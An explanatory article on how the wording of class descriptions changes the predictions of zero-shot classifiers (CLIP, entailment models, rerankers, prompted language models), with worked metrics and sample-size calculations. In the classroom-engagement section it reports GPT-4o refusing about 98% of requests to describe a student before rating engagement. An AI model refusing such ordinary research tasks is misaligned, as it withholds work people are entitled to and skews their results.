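# How the wording of class descriptions affects zero-shot classifiers, and what combining several descriptions can do about it

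## How does a model sort items into classes it was never trained on?

Zero-shot classification assigns items to classes for which a model has seen no labelled examples. The items can be sentences, images or single words within a sentence. The user writes a short text about each class, and the model picks the class whose text best fits the item. This helps when labelling is too expensive or the classes keep changing. For example, a bank may want to sort customer messages by what the customer is asking for, then add a new category a week later. But the text is the only information the user gives the model about a class, so changing its wording can change the answers.

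Suppose a news agency wants to sort sentences such as "Apple had a poor year in Europe" into two classes, Company and Fruit. A class description is the text that tells the model what a class is. The description of Company could be the bare name, a template (a fixed sentence with a slot for the name, such as "This text is about a {class}"), or a definition such as "a business that sells goods or services". Definitions can be long. *Leveraging Type Descriptions for Zero-shot Named Entity Recognition and Classification* (Aly, Vlachos and McDonald, 2021) uses some definitions taken from guidelines for human annotators, and these range from 4 to 129 tokens (words or pieces of words). A bare name is often ambiguous. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs,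 which has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds. *Description Boosting for Zero-Shot Entity and Relation Classification* (Picco, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with the classes Company and Fruits, in which a small edit to the Company description changes the model's answer.

Researchers define "zero-shot" in different ways. In *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*, Yin, Hay and Roth (2019) distinguish a restrictive definition, under which the model is trained on labelled examples of some classes and must then handle others of the same kind, from a "wild" one, under which it gets no labelled data for the task. Aly and colleagues used the restrictive definition. They trained their model on labelled people, organisations, places and dates, then tested whether it could find buildings and works of art. Both definitions allow the model to have encountered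 the concept before, and the web text used in pretraining contains a great deal about Apple. Aarab (2026), in *BTZSC*, a benchmark of 22 English datasets, acknowledges that some models may have been exposed to the test datasets themselves during pretraining.

### The description takes the place of learned weights

Write x for the item, d_c for the description of class c, and s(x, d_c) for a number that measures how well the two match. The model then predicts

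ŷ = argmax over c of s(x, d_c),

which is to say the class with the highest score. Nearly everything that distinguishes one zero-shot classifier from another lies in how it computes s.

Unlike a zero-shot classifier, an ordinary supervised classifier makes no use of what its classes are called. In the standard set-up, described in *Generative or Discriminative?* (2025), an encoder turns the text into a vector h, a list of numbers. The classifier holds a matrix W with one row of weights for each class, and it learns those weights from labelled examples. The score for class c is the dot product of h with that class's row, found by multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. Yin and colleagues observe that such classifiers reduce labels to index numbers, so renaming the class Company to "class 7" would leave every prediction the same.

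A zero-shot classifier has no examples from which to learn the row of weights for Company. A text encoder converts the class description into a vector, which is used in place of that row. Radford and colleagues interpret the text encoder in their own model as generating the weights of a linear classifier. Adding a class therefore takes only one sentence of text, but rewriting a description also rewrites the weights, and there is no labelled data to correct bad weights.

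### Separate encoders

The simplest way to compute s is to encode the item and the description separately and compare the two vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from −1 to 1 and depends only on the vectors' directions.

Sentence encoders work this way for text. Basile, Franco-Salvador and Rosso (2022), in *Unsupervised Ranking and Aggregation of Label Descriptions for Zero-Shot Classifiers*, call the label descriptions the key component that turns a model of semantic similarity into a classifier. The method also takes little compute, because the user encodes each description once and stores the result. Each new text then needs only one pass through the encoder, however many classes there are.

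The best-known example for images is OpenAI's CLIP. Radford and colleagues trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. For each batch of N pairs, training raised the cosine similarity between the image and text embeddings of the N true pairs and lowered it for the N² − N false ones. Because CLIP wasn't trained to recognise a fixed list of objects, users can choose their own classes. To classify a photograph, they encode a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a crane.", and pick the class whose embedding is closest to the photograph's.

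*ZS-BERT* (Chen and Li, 2021) applies the same idea to relations between two entities in a sentence. It describes the relation "publisher", for example, as "Organization or person responsible for publishing books, games or software". A pretrained sentence encoder, left unchanged, turns each description into a vector. A second encoder learns from relations with labelled examples to place each sentence near the description of its relation and away from the closest wrong one. When a sentence expresses a new relation, the model picks the description whose vector has the largest dot product with the sentence's vector. Unlike cosine similarity, the dot product also depends on the lengths of the vectors.

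### Softmax, margin and decision boundary

If a sentence encoder gives "Apple had a poor year in Europe" a cosine similarity of 0.31 with the Company description and 0.27 with the Fruit description, the classifier predicts Company. The margin, the difference between the two highest scores, is 0.04.

To turn scores into probabilities, most systems use the softmax function. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to 1. Dong, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels*, give the version that CLIP uses:

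p(c | x) = exp(s(x, d_c) / τ) / Σ_k exp(s(x, d_k) / τ)

The sum runs over all classes k, and the temperature τ is a positive number that controls how strongly differences between scores affect the probabilities. With τ = 0.07, the value at which CLIP's training started, the Apple sentence gets a 64% probability of Company. With τ = 0.01, the smallest value the training allowed, it gets 98%. The scores and the prediction are the same in both cases, so a high probability can come from a very small difference between scores.

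The decision boundary between two classes is the set of inputs for which they score equally. An input with a small margin lies close to it, in the sense that a small change in either score is enough to change the answer. If a new wording of the Company description brought its score down from 0.31 to 0.26, the prediction would become Fruit, although the sentence had not changed. With separate encoders the boundary has a simple shape. Write f(x) for the vector of the input and g(d) for that of a description, all scaled to length 1. The boundary is then the flat surface on which

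f(x) · (g(d_Company) − g(d_Fruit)) = 0,

and its position depends on nothing but the two descriptions.

### Encoding the text and the description together

Separate encoders compress a description into one vector before any input arrives. A joint encoder, or cross-encoder, reads the input and the description as one sequence, so each word in one can influence how the model represents each word in the other. SMXM, a model by Aly and colleagues, does this for named entities. Its input is the sentence, a separator and the description of one class. For each word in the sentence, the encoder produces a vector that depends on the description, and a final layer turns that vector into a score. The final layer uses the same weights for every class, so here too only the description distinguishes one class from another. In their example, the model can connect "Shantou Harbour" with "infrastructure (streets,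 bridges)" in the description of the class Facility, without any labelled facilities in training.

Most words in a sentence name no entity, so SMXM also needs a class for "none of these". Describing that class would mean describing what something is not, and what belongs in it changes with the list of classes. Facility was not on the list in training, so "Huaqiao Park" counted as a non-entity, but at test time such a park is a facility. The researchers prefer to build the score for this class partly from the representations of the other classes. The news agency would face a similar problem with a sentence about the weather, because picking the highest score would label it Company or Fruit unless someone added a third option.

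Joint reading costs more. The model needs one pass for every pair of text and description, so fifty classes mean fifty passes per sentence.

Entailment models are joint encoders trained on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. Yin and colleagues turned classification into this task by using the input as the premise and writing a hypothesis for each class, such as "this text is about sports". Each hypothesis contained either the class name or its dictionary definition, which for sports is "an active diversion requiring physical exertion and competition". The score for a class is how strongly the input entails its hypothesis. Because the model judges each hypothesis separately, it can assign several classes to one text, or none.

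There is some doubt about what such models learn. In *Issues with Entailment-based Zero-shot Text Classification*, Ma, Yao and colleagues (2021) found that performance varied hugely between datasets and suspected that the models relied on superficial word patterns. They also reported competitive results from BERT, a pretrained text encoder, without entailment training. Aarab, however, found that untuned encoders did far worse than their entailment-trained versions. The two results may not conflict, because Aarab compared the untuned encoders' vectors by cosine similarity, and another way of getting an answer from these encoders might have worked better.

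Rerankers, which search engines use to order results by relevance, are another variant. The text to classify acts as the search query and the class descriptions as the documents. One recent type is a language model that answers "yes" or "no" to whether a text and a description match. The score is the probability the model assigns to "yes".

### Prompting a language model with a list of definitions

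A user can also put the text and all the class descriptions into one prompt and ask a language model to choose. Puri and Catanzaro (2019), in *Zero-shot Text Classification With Generative Language Models*, took this approach early on, training GPT-2 to answer multiple-choice questions about a document. Their model generated its answers freely and occasionally produced one that was not on the list. It once combined "Education & Reference" and "Science & Mathematics" into "Education & Mathematics". Aarab prevents this by giving each description a letter and applying the softmax only to the model's scores for those letters.

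Current systems often give the model full definitions of the classes. The prompt in *SAM-NER* (2026) lists the candidate entity types with their definitions, and the model must choose only from that list. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026), a model labels a text using one written definition of a concept such as protest, and the researchers then replace that definition with a competing one.

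With separate encoders, or with one pass per description, editing the description of Fruit doesn't change the score for Company. The same edit can change how a prompted language model judges Company if the model reads the whole list at once, because each description is part of the context for the others. A user who sees only the written answer also can't see any scores or the margin between them.

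### Scoring the label given the text, or the text given the label

A language model assigns probabilities to strings of words, so it can score how well a text matches a class description in either direction. Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*, illustrate this with the film review "A three-hour cinema master class". The direct method computes how probable "It was great" and "It was terrible" are as continuations of the review. The channel method computes how probable the review is as a continuation of each sentence.

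Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(c | x) = p(x | c) p(c) / p(x)

The term p(x) is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which class scores highest. If all classes are equally common, p(c) doesn't either, and comparing p(x | c) is enough. But the classes may be far from equally common. If nine in ten of the agency's sentences are about companies, the channel method doesn't account for that unless the user puts p(c) back in.

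The channel method has to predict every word of the input, while the direct method only has to predict a label. The channel method also scores the same text under every class, whereas direct scoring of written-out descriptions compares strings of different lengths, and longer strings tend to be less probable. Neither method is always more accurate. In Min and colleagues' zero-shot tests with GPT-2, the channel method raised average accuracy from 20.7% to 48.7% on Yahoo questions sorted into ten topics, but lowered it from 38.7% to 30.5% on TREC, where questions are sorted by the type of answer they call for.

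The literature usually calls the first direction discriminative and the second generative, as *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) does. The terms can be confusing because people also call any model that writes text "generative", even though asking a chatbot which class a sentence belongs to is discriminative classification. In *Gen-Z*, Kumar, Park and Tsvetkov (2023) use the generative direction, scoring the text given a description such as "This Reddit post contains hate speech about race". They left instruction-tuned models out of their tests because they considered those models' training suited only to the discriminative direction.

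### Precision, recall and macro-F1

Researchers test a classifier on items whose true classes they know. Suppose the agency has 100 such sentences, 90 about companies and 10 about fruit. Precision for a class is the share of the items assigned to it that belong there. Recall is the share of the items belonging to the class that the classifier assigns to it. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), which is low whenever either is low.

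| Class | True items | Predicted items | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 90 | 91 | 85 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Fruit | 10 | 9 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Accuracy, the share of all items that the classifier gets right, is 89%. Macro-F1, the plain average of the classes' F1 scores, is 0.68. A useless classifier that always answered Company would have a higher accuracy, 90%, but a macro-F1 of only 0.47, because its F1 score on Fruit would be zero. The gap between accuracy and macro-F1 can be much wider in practice. Picco and colleagues report an accuracy of 86% but a macro-F1 of 29% for SMXM on a dataset of named entities, presumably because accuracy also counts every ordinary word that the model correctly leaves unlabelled.

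Macro-F1 is the main measure in Aarab, who compared 38 models from the different families.

| How the model computes the score | Passes per text | Best average macro-F1 in Aarab |
|---|---|---|
| Separate encoders | One, with stored descriptions | 0.62 |
| Entailment model | One per class | 0.60 |
| Reranker | One per class | 0.72 |
| Prompted language model, up to 12 billion parameters | One, with all descriptions in the prompt | 0.67 |

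The size limit leaves out the largest language models, so the table is a poor guide to what the strongest current systems can do. The task also matters more than the model family. The best reranker averaged 0.92 on sentiment but 0.49 on emotions. Aarab used one fixed template per dataset for all models and tuned none of them, which makes the comparison fair, but each score depends on that particular wording as well as on the model.

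## How far do predictions move when only the wording of a class changes?

Rewording the class descriptions can leave a classifier's accuracy almost unchanged or cut it by more than half. If researchers have labelled test items, they measure the effect by comparing accuracy or F1 under each wording. Without labels, they can still compute the flip rate, which is the share of items whose predicted class changes between two wordings. The flip rate is never smaller than the gap in accuracy, because a prediction must change to go from right to wrong or wrong to right. But it can be much larger. If a new description of Company corrects the predictions for 50 of the news agency's sentences and makes 50 others wrong, accuracy stays the same although 100 predictions have changed.

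Most published figures are differences in accuracy or F1, so they understate how many predictions changed. Many also combine the effects of paraphrases, which keep the meaning, with those of edits that add or remove information.

### Early results with smaller models

In 2019, Puri and Catanzaro gave their 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 two sets of class descriptions for each of five datasets. The differences look trivial to a human reader. For reviews, "Positive Sentiment" or "Positive polarity" became "positive". For news, "World News" became "World" and "Science & Technology" became "Sci/Tech". For encyclopedia entries, they deleted the spaces, so "Mean Of Transportation" became "MeanOfTransportation".

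| Dataset | Accuracy, better descriptions | Accuracy, poorer descriptions | Answers not on the list, poorer descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 63.2% | 35.9% | 44.3% |
| Amazon reviews | 81.2% | 64.3% | 22.1% |
| Encyclopedia entries (DBpedia) | 53.9% | 45.0% | 0.05% |
| News (AG News) | 69.0% | 62.6% | 0% |
| Yelp reviews | 74.4% | 68.0% | 23.4% |

The 27-point loss on film reviews came mostly from answers that were neither of the two classes, all of which count as errors. About 64% of the answers that did name one of the classes were correct (35.9 out of 55.7), much as before. A system like Aarab's, which lets the model choose only between the listed classes, would prevent such off-list answers, but nobody knows how the model would have classified the other 44% of the reviews. Off-list answers don't explain the losses of 9 points on encyclopedia entries and 6 on news,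 because almost every answer there was a listed class. GPT-2 is long out of date, so these numbers are a poor guide to how much a current model would lose.

Picco and colleagues call their Company and Fruits case a toy example, and one chosen sentence can only show that a small edit can change an answer. So they also tested SMXM with 100 descriptions of each class, generated by four methods. GPT-2 continued the original description, a model trained on the openings of Wikipedia articles extended it, and two other models summarised or paraphrased it. They plotted the F1 scores for three classes of general entities and five biomedical ones. The scores varied widely within classes, and no method was best for every class.

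Their results with a single generated description per class, picked from each method's output by an automatic score, show roughly how large the effect is. On the general entities, macro-F1 ranged from 19.5% with summaries to 32.8% with GPT-2's continuations, compared with 29.1% for the original descriptions. The ranking of the methods changed with the task. On Wikidata relations classified with ZS-BERT, GPT-2's continuations gave the worst result of the four methods, 11.7%, while the original descriptions reached 31.0%.

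Many of the generated texts weren't paraphrases. One summary of the Facility description turned Massachusetts General Hospital into a reporter speaking live from outside a hospital. One continuation of the description for works of art added "Also available on iTunes". The spread therefore reflects a mixture of rewordings, additions and nonsense. Careful human paraphrases would probably produce a narrower spread.

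### Templates and synonyms in recent image models

Changing the template can still make a recent model perform very badly. *Hyper3-CLIP* (Mahmood, Rueda-Toicen and colleagues, 2026) compared three CLIP-style models on photographs of food, birds and flowers. It tested them twice with the same class names, once with the official templates for these datasets, such as "food : {}.", "birding : {}." and "flowers : {}.", and once with "a photo of a {}." for everything.

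| Model | Average accuracy, official templates | Average accuracy, "a photo of a {}." |
|---|---|---|
| HyCoCLIP | 33.1% | 35.9% |
| UNCHA | 33.9% | 37.9% |
| Hyper3-CLIP | 3.3% | 42.1% |

On these three datasets, two of the models gained 3 to 4 points from the photo template, while Hyper3-CLIP, the researchers' own model, went from almost useless to the best of the three. That change moved Hyper3-CLIP from last to first in the average over all 16 datasets, even though the results on the other 13 stayed fixed. It averaged 40.6% with the official templates and 47.8% with the photo template. A user who had compared the templates only on UNCHA would have found little difference and could not have known how much the wording affects Hyper3-CLIP.

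Yin, Wang and Hu (2025), in *Constrained Prompt Enhancement for Improving Zero-Shot Generalization of Vision-Language Models*, kept the template and changed the class name. On Oxford Flowers, a set of flower photographs, they replaced names with synonyms, such as "campanula" or "bellflowers" for "canterbury bell". Accuracy on individual flowers changed considerably with the choice of name, and using all the names together worked better than using one. Campanula is strictly a whole genus, so that swap also makes the class a little broader.

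Yin, Wang and Hu found that using five synonyms per class instead of one raised average accuracy over ten datasets modestly, from 70.6% to 72.6%. A sixth synonym brought no further improvement. They measured this within their full method, which also adds generated descriptions and matches them to crops of the image.

### Different ways of describing an engaged classroom

*Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition* (Goyal, Shah and Rao, 2026) reports an even wider gap. The study had five models rate student engagement in 1,168 classroom images from 0 to 3, and gave CLIP three sets of class descriptions.

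| Approach | CLIP's description of the highest level | CLIP's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "a classroom where the majority of students are highly engaged" | 14.4% |
| Behaviour | "a classroom where students are actively focused, raising hands, showing curiosity" | 24.7% |
| Mood and posture | "a classroom with excited, curious students showing highly alert posture" | 67.3% |

CLIP's accuracy differed by 53 percentage points between the plain descriptions and those of mood and posture, so at least 53% of its answers must have changed. The highest level, 3, accounted for 54.5% of the images, so always answering 3 would have been more accurate than CLIP with either of the other two sets.

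These descriptions differ in content as well as wording, so the experiment doesn't test paraphrases. But users face a similar choice, because all three are sensible ways to describe an engaged class. A user couldn't have told which was best by reading them. The true ratings were based on what each student was doing, such as raising a hand, writing or using a phone. The behaviour descriptions name those actions, yet CLIP scored 43 points lower with them than with the descriptions of mood and posture.

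The language model GPT-4o, which received full prompts instead of templates, did best with a list of behaviours, however. It scored 67.9% with that prompt, 51.8% when it had to describe the class before rating it, and 39.1% with the bare scale. A wording that works well for one model may therefore work badly for another. Predictions that stay the same under rewording are also not necessarily useful. BLIP-VQA, an older model that answers questions about images, scored 33.6% with every prompt because it put every image at level 2.

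Goyal and colleagues also tested the models on webcam pictures of individual students, and none did much better than chance. One prompt told GPT-4o to describe the student before giving a rating, and the model refused about 98% of the time. The researchers' program recorded each refusal as level 2, a common rating in this dataset, so this prompt had the highest accuracy of any GPT-4o prompt, 36.0%.

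### Names, definitions and policies in language models

In text classification, the effect of adding definitions depends on the classes. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared prompts that listed only category names with prompts that also gave definitions. They measured weighted F1, in which larger classes count for more.

| Texts | Llama-3.3-70B, names only | Llama-3.3-70B, with definitions | Mistral-7B, names only | Mistral-7B, with definitions |
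|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of political violence in Pakistan | 0.591 | 0.704 | 0.449 | 0.548 |
| Sentences from party manifestos | 0.443 | 0.485 | 0.394 | 0.404 |
| News reports of US protests | 0.664 | 0.652 | 0.665 | 0.658 |

Definitions added 10 to 11 points for political violence and slightly lowered the scores for protests. This may be because names such as "rally" and "march" already give a model most of the information it needs. Mishra and colleagues also shuffled the definitions, pairing each category name with another category's definition. Mistral-7B's answers matched the original pairing for 56% of the protest reports and the new one for only 11%. So even a complete change of definition can leave many predictions unchanged.

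The effect of a paraphrase can vary widely between language models. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), where models decide whether to flag content under a written policy, a paraphrase of the policy cut Llama-3.1-8B's false-alarm rate on one benchmark from 97% to 49%, while the rates of two other models changed by 3 points or less. The measured effect also depends on which prompts researchers test. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026), which covers ten models and ten prompt variants per setting, attributes a significant part of the variation to prompts that don't specify the task fully. Experiments with very bare prompts may therefore overstate how much wording affects predictions for users who write complete instructions.

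### What it costs to have no labels

The researchers in all these studies had labels, so they could measure which wording was better. A zero-shot user typically writes one description per class and has no labels to test it with. This is much like picking a wording at random, and its accuracy may be well below the average over many wordings.

Even without labels, a user would notice if 44% of the answers weren't on the list, or if every image was assigned the same level. But a user needs labels to notice a fall in accuracy from 84% to 80%. If the agency tries two descriptions of Company, it can see that they produce different predictions for some sentences, but not which description is right more often.

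Published accuracies can hide the effect of wording. Puri and Catanzaro compared class descriptions on 2,000 labelled examples per dataset before running their final tests. That is a sound way to choose a wording, but a user without labelled examples can't do the same and should expect somewhat lower accuracy on average.

The number of labels needed to compare two wordings follows from a short calculation. Suppose wordings A and B disagree on 10% of the agency's sentences, and A is 4 points more accurate. With only two classes, exactly one wording is right whenever they disagree. A must then be right and B wrong on 7% of all sentences, and B right and A wrong on 3%. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results of this kind, compares the split between these two groups with the even split one would expect if the wordings were equally accurate. The approximate number of texts needed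 is

n ≈ [1.96 √p + 0.84 √(p − δ²)]² / δ²

where p is the share of texts on which the wordings disagree and δ is the gap in accuracy. The figure 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level. The figure 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. With p = 0.10 and δ = 0.04,

n ≈ (0.620 + 0.264)² / 0.0016 ≈ 488,

so the agency needs about 490 labelled sentences. Testing each wording on a separate sample would be far less efficient. If the accuracies were 84% and 80%, it would take about 1,450 sentences for each wording.

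Detecting a smaller gap takes many more labels. If the wordings still disagree on 10% of sentences, a gap of 2 points requires about 1,960 labelled sentences and a gap of 1 point about 7,850. But if two wordings disagree on half the texts and differ by 40 points, about 22 labels are enough. A few dozen labels would therefore have been enough to detect the worst failures in the image studies, but they are too few for choosing between two reasonable descriptions.

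McNemar's test uses only the sentences on which the two wordings disagree, so if the agency already has both wordings, it can skip most of the labelling. It can run both on 490 unlabelled sentences and label only the 49 or so where the answers differ. It should expect A to be right on about 34 of them and B on about 15. This shows which wording is better, but not how accurate either one is. With more than two classes, both answers can be wrong, and the test doesn't count those sentences.

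### How the choice of wording can change a study's conclusions

Social scientists often use predicted classes as data, for example to test whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Suppose a researcher classifies 1,000 sentences from each party, and the true share of right-wing sentences is 30% in both. With one wording of the class description, the classifier labels every sentence correctly. With another, it mislabels 50 Conservative sentences as right-wing. Accuracy is still 97.5%, but because all the errors fall on one party, the estimated shares are now 35% for the Conservatives and 30% for Labour, and a standard test finds a significant difference (p ≈ 0.02).

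Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often model labels lead to wrong conclusions. The title refers to choices of model, prompt or settings that produce wrong conclusions, whether on purpose or by accident. They ran 18 language models on 37 annotation tasks from 21 datasets, with five to seven prompts per task. Of the 199 prompts, 72 were paraphrases the researchers generated. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels.

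At least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. This fell to 69.7% with only the seven best models. Where the human labels did show a significant difference, at least one combination missed it for 98.1% of the hypotheses, and at least one reversed its direction for 68.3%.

These percentages describe what a dishonest researcher could achieve by trying combinations of model and prompt until one gave the desired result, and they depend heavily on the number of attempts. Each hypothesis had at least 90 combinations. In the study's baseline, random labels produced a false positive 8% of the time, so 90 independent attempts with random labels would almost always produce at least one.

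Baumann and colleagues estimate that an honest researcher who picks one reasonable combination has a 31% risk of a wrong conclusion with the best models and a 50% risk with the smallest, against 53% for random labels. Each figure averages the error rate for hypotheses where the human labels show a difference and the rate for those where they don't. GPT-4o's labels, for instance, showed a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none, and failed to show a difference in 32% of the cases where the human labels did. Higher accuracy reduced the risk but did not remove it. On one task, the risk was still 16% with a weighted F1 of 96%.

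It is hard to say how much of this comes from wording, because the models and the prompts vary together. Baumann and colleagues report that prompt design accounts for less than 1% of the variation their regression explains, which is itself just 15% of the total. But the regression measures prompt design only by how detailed the prompt was and whether it included worked examples. It also controls for the F1 score, so if a paraphrase did harm by lowering F1, that harm would appear as an effect of F1. The study is therefore strong evidence that the whole set-up matters, but much weaker evidence about the effect of paraphrasing alone.

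Newer evidence is more favourable to language models. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) replicated 14 political science papers with 13 language models and three trained human coders. Recent models agreed with the coders about as often as the coders agreed with each other, and the disagreements were concentrated in texts on which the coders also disagreed. Baumann and colleagues had tried to remove such texts, but many of their datasets had only one human label per text, so some ambiguous cases probably remained. They also used older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. Still, human-level agreement doesn't guarantee the same conclusion from a statistical test, since labels from two human coders can also give results on opposite sides of a significance threshold.

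Baumann and colleagues found that analysing just 100 human labels, and ignoring the model's labels, kept the false-positive rate at around 10%. But analyses of small samples miss real differences, and even with 1,000 human labels the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%. To prevent deliberate manipulation, they recommend that researchers register their models and prompts before the analysis and report the results for every combination they tried.

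## Why can a small rewording change the answer?

A rewording changes a prediction when it moves the scores by more than the item's margin. This happens more often when the new wording moves the scores further or when more items were already close to the decision boundary. An edit that looks trivial to a reader can move the scores a lot, for example because the new label word is rarer or the old one had several meanings.

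### How the boundary moves

With separate encoders, the flat boundary between Company and Fruit is perpendicular to the difference between the two description vectors, g(d_Company) − g(d_Fruit). A new Company description has a slightly different vector, so this difference changes direction and the boundary turns with it. The Company score of a sentence x changes by

Δ(x) = f(x) · (g(d′_Company) − g(d_Company)),

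where d′_Company is the new description. The change differs from one sentence to the next. A description that mentions factories might raise the score of a sentence about a carmaker and lower that of a sentence about a bank.

Even a close paraphrase can change a score substantially. If the old and new descriptions have a cosine similarity of 0.98, their vectors are √(2 − 2 × 0.98) = 0.2 apart, so a score could change by as much as 0.2. Most changes will be far smaller, but the Apple sentence had a margin of only 0.04, so a change just over that size could be enough to change the answer.

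A prediction flips when a new wording changes the score difference by more than the margin and in the opposite direction. Suppose the classifier assigns three sentences to Company, and a new wording lowers each sentence's Company score by 0.02.

| Company score minus Fruit score, before | After | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.01 | Changes to Fruit |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | Stays Company |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | Stays Company |

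Sentences that the classifier already assigned to Fruit move further from the boundary, so none of them flips.

The flip rate therefore depends on the data as well as the wording. This rewording changes 1% of the predictions if Company leads by less than 0.02 on 10 of the agency's 1,000 sentences, and 30% if it leads by less than 0.02 on 300 of them.

Joint encoders and prompted language models have no flat boundary of this kind, but a rewording can still change their answer by moving the margin between two answers past zero. In *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how the margin changed when they added an irrelevant passage to yes-or-no questions about images. They defined the margin m as the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". With the passage, the margin was roughly a · m + b, where a and b are constants fitted to each model and dataset. The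 model therefore answered "yes" when the original margin was above about −b/a, instead of above zero.

For the model LLaVA-1.5-7B, this threshold was about 1.9 on POPE, a set of questions about which objects are in a picture, and 2.0 on MME, a broader test. But the passage changed 2.3% of the answers on POPE and 9.0% on MME. The most likely explanation is that more of the MME questions had small margins. Accuracy on MME rose by only 0.1 points, so these changes cannot be seen from accuracy alone.

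Items very close to the boundary can flip even when the wording stays the same. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) had GPT-4.1 judge which of two answers to a prompt was better, then ran the same instructions again. The verdict changed for 43% of the prompts that the model had scored as a tie, but for only about 5% of those with the largest margins.

### Why paraphrases get different scores in a language model

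One might expect a good language model to represent two paraphrases almost identically. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, tested this with 12 prompt templates of the same meaning. Their analysis starts from an approximate upper limit on how much the log-probability of an answer can change:

|Δ log p| ≤ ‖∇ log p‖ · ‖Δh‖

Here Δh is the difference between the model's internal vectors for the two prompts, and the gradient ∇ log p measures how much the answer's log-probability changes as those vectors change. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance ‖Δh‖ between paraphrases grew from nearly 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. In an image classifier that Liu and Chu trained for comparison, pictures of the same class instead moved closer together through most of the layers.

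The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. Liu and Chu scaled the image classifier's vectors to length 1 before measuring distances, but the language model's distance of 70 is impossible between vectors of that length. Part of the growth in the language model may therefore reflect vectors getting longer. A high upper limit on the change in the answer also doesn't mean that the change will be large. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which they forced the two prompts' vectors to be equal at one layer, which consistently reduced the sensitivity to wording. All the language models in the study were small, with at most 4 billion parameters.

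### Some label words are likelier whatever the input

If a language model scores each class by the probability of its label word, some words have an advantage before the model has seen any input. For a label word w and an input x,

log P(w | x) = log P(w) + log [P(w | x) / P(w)].

The first term is the word's base rate, which is the same for every input. The second measures how much this input raises or lowers the word's probability. Suppose a user replaces the label "bad" with "atrocious", which has a base rate 50 times lower. Even if the second term stays the same, the negative class's score falls by log 50 ≈ 3.9 on every review, and any review previously classified as negative by a smaller margin is now classified as positive.

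Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers*, measured how much of the sensitivity to wording comes from such constant preferences. They ran FLAN-T5 large, a small instruction-tuned model, with six prompts and 25 pairs of label words per two-class task. On film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, accuracy averaged 78.8%, with a standard deviation of 14.0 points across the combinations of prompt and label words. They then used the labelled data to find the best constant weight for each class in each combination, which raised average accuracy to 91.2% and reduced the standard deviation to 1.5 points.

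These weights are the same for every review, so nearly all of the original spread must have come from a constant preference for one class. That preference explains less of the spread on SNLI, a three-class entailment task, where the best weights reduced the standard deviation only from 13.7 to 8.2 points. Finding the best weights requires labels, but some other corrections work without them.

Word frequency seems to be a poor predictor of these preferences, although it is the obvious explanation for them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that favours "good" over "atrocious" because it saw "good" more often in training. But *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) examined cases where models' answers collapsed towards one of two label words. Where one word was at least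 2.5 times as common as the other, models favoured the more common word in only 7 of 14 cases, no better than chance.

The length of a class name also affects the answer, because the probability of a name is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. On Yahoo questions, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters chose short names such as "Health" and "Sports" far too often. The usual remedy is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that this favours names with predictable endings.

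Suppose "Sports" is one token with a probability of 0.10, and the three tokens of "Business & Finance" have probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. If the classifier multiplies the token probabilities, "Business & Finance" gets 0.072 and "Sports" scores higher. If it takes their geometric mean, "Business & Finance" gets 0.42 and scores higher. Shortening that name to "Business" would change its score under either method, although a human reader would hardly notice the difference.

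### Synonyms compete for probability

A language model spreads its probability over every possible string, including many that mean the same thing. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "whirlpool bath", but much of the probability goes to "bathtub", which isn't on the list. In another of the paper's examples, GPT-3 is asked for the most populous nation in North America and gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". If the first option is changed to "U.S. of A.", "Canada" gets the higher probability, because most of the probability for the United States goes to more common ways of writing its name.

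This competition can change only some answers. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that the unlisted strings share the probability left over by the listed options. If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 remains. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that option would reach only 0.45. Competition can change the answer only if the leftover probability is at least as large as the gap between the top two options.

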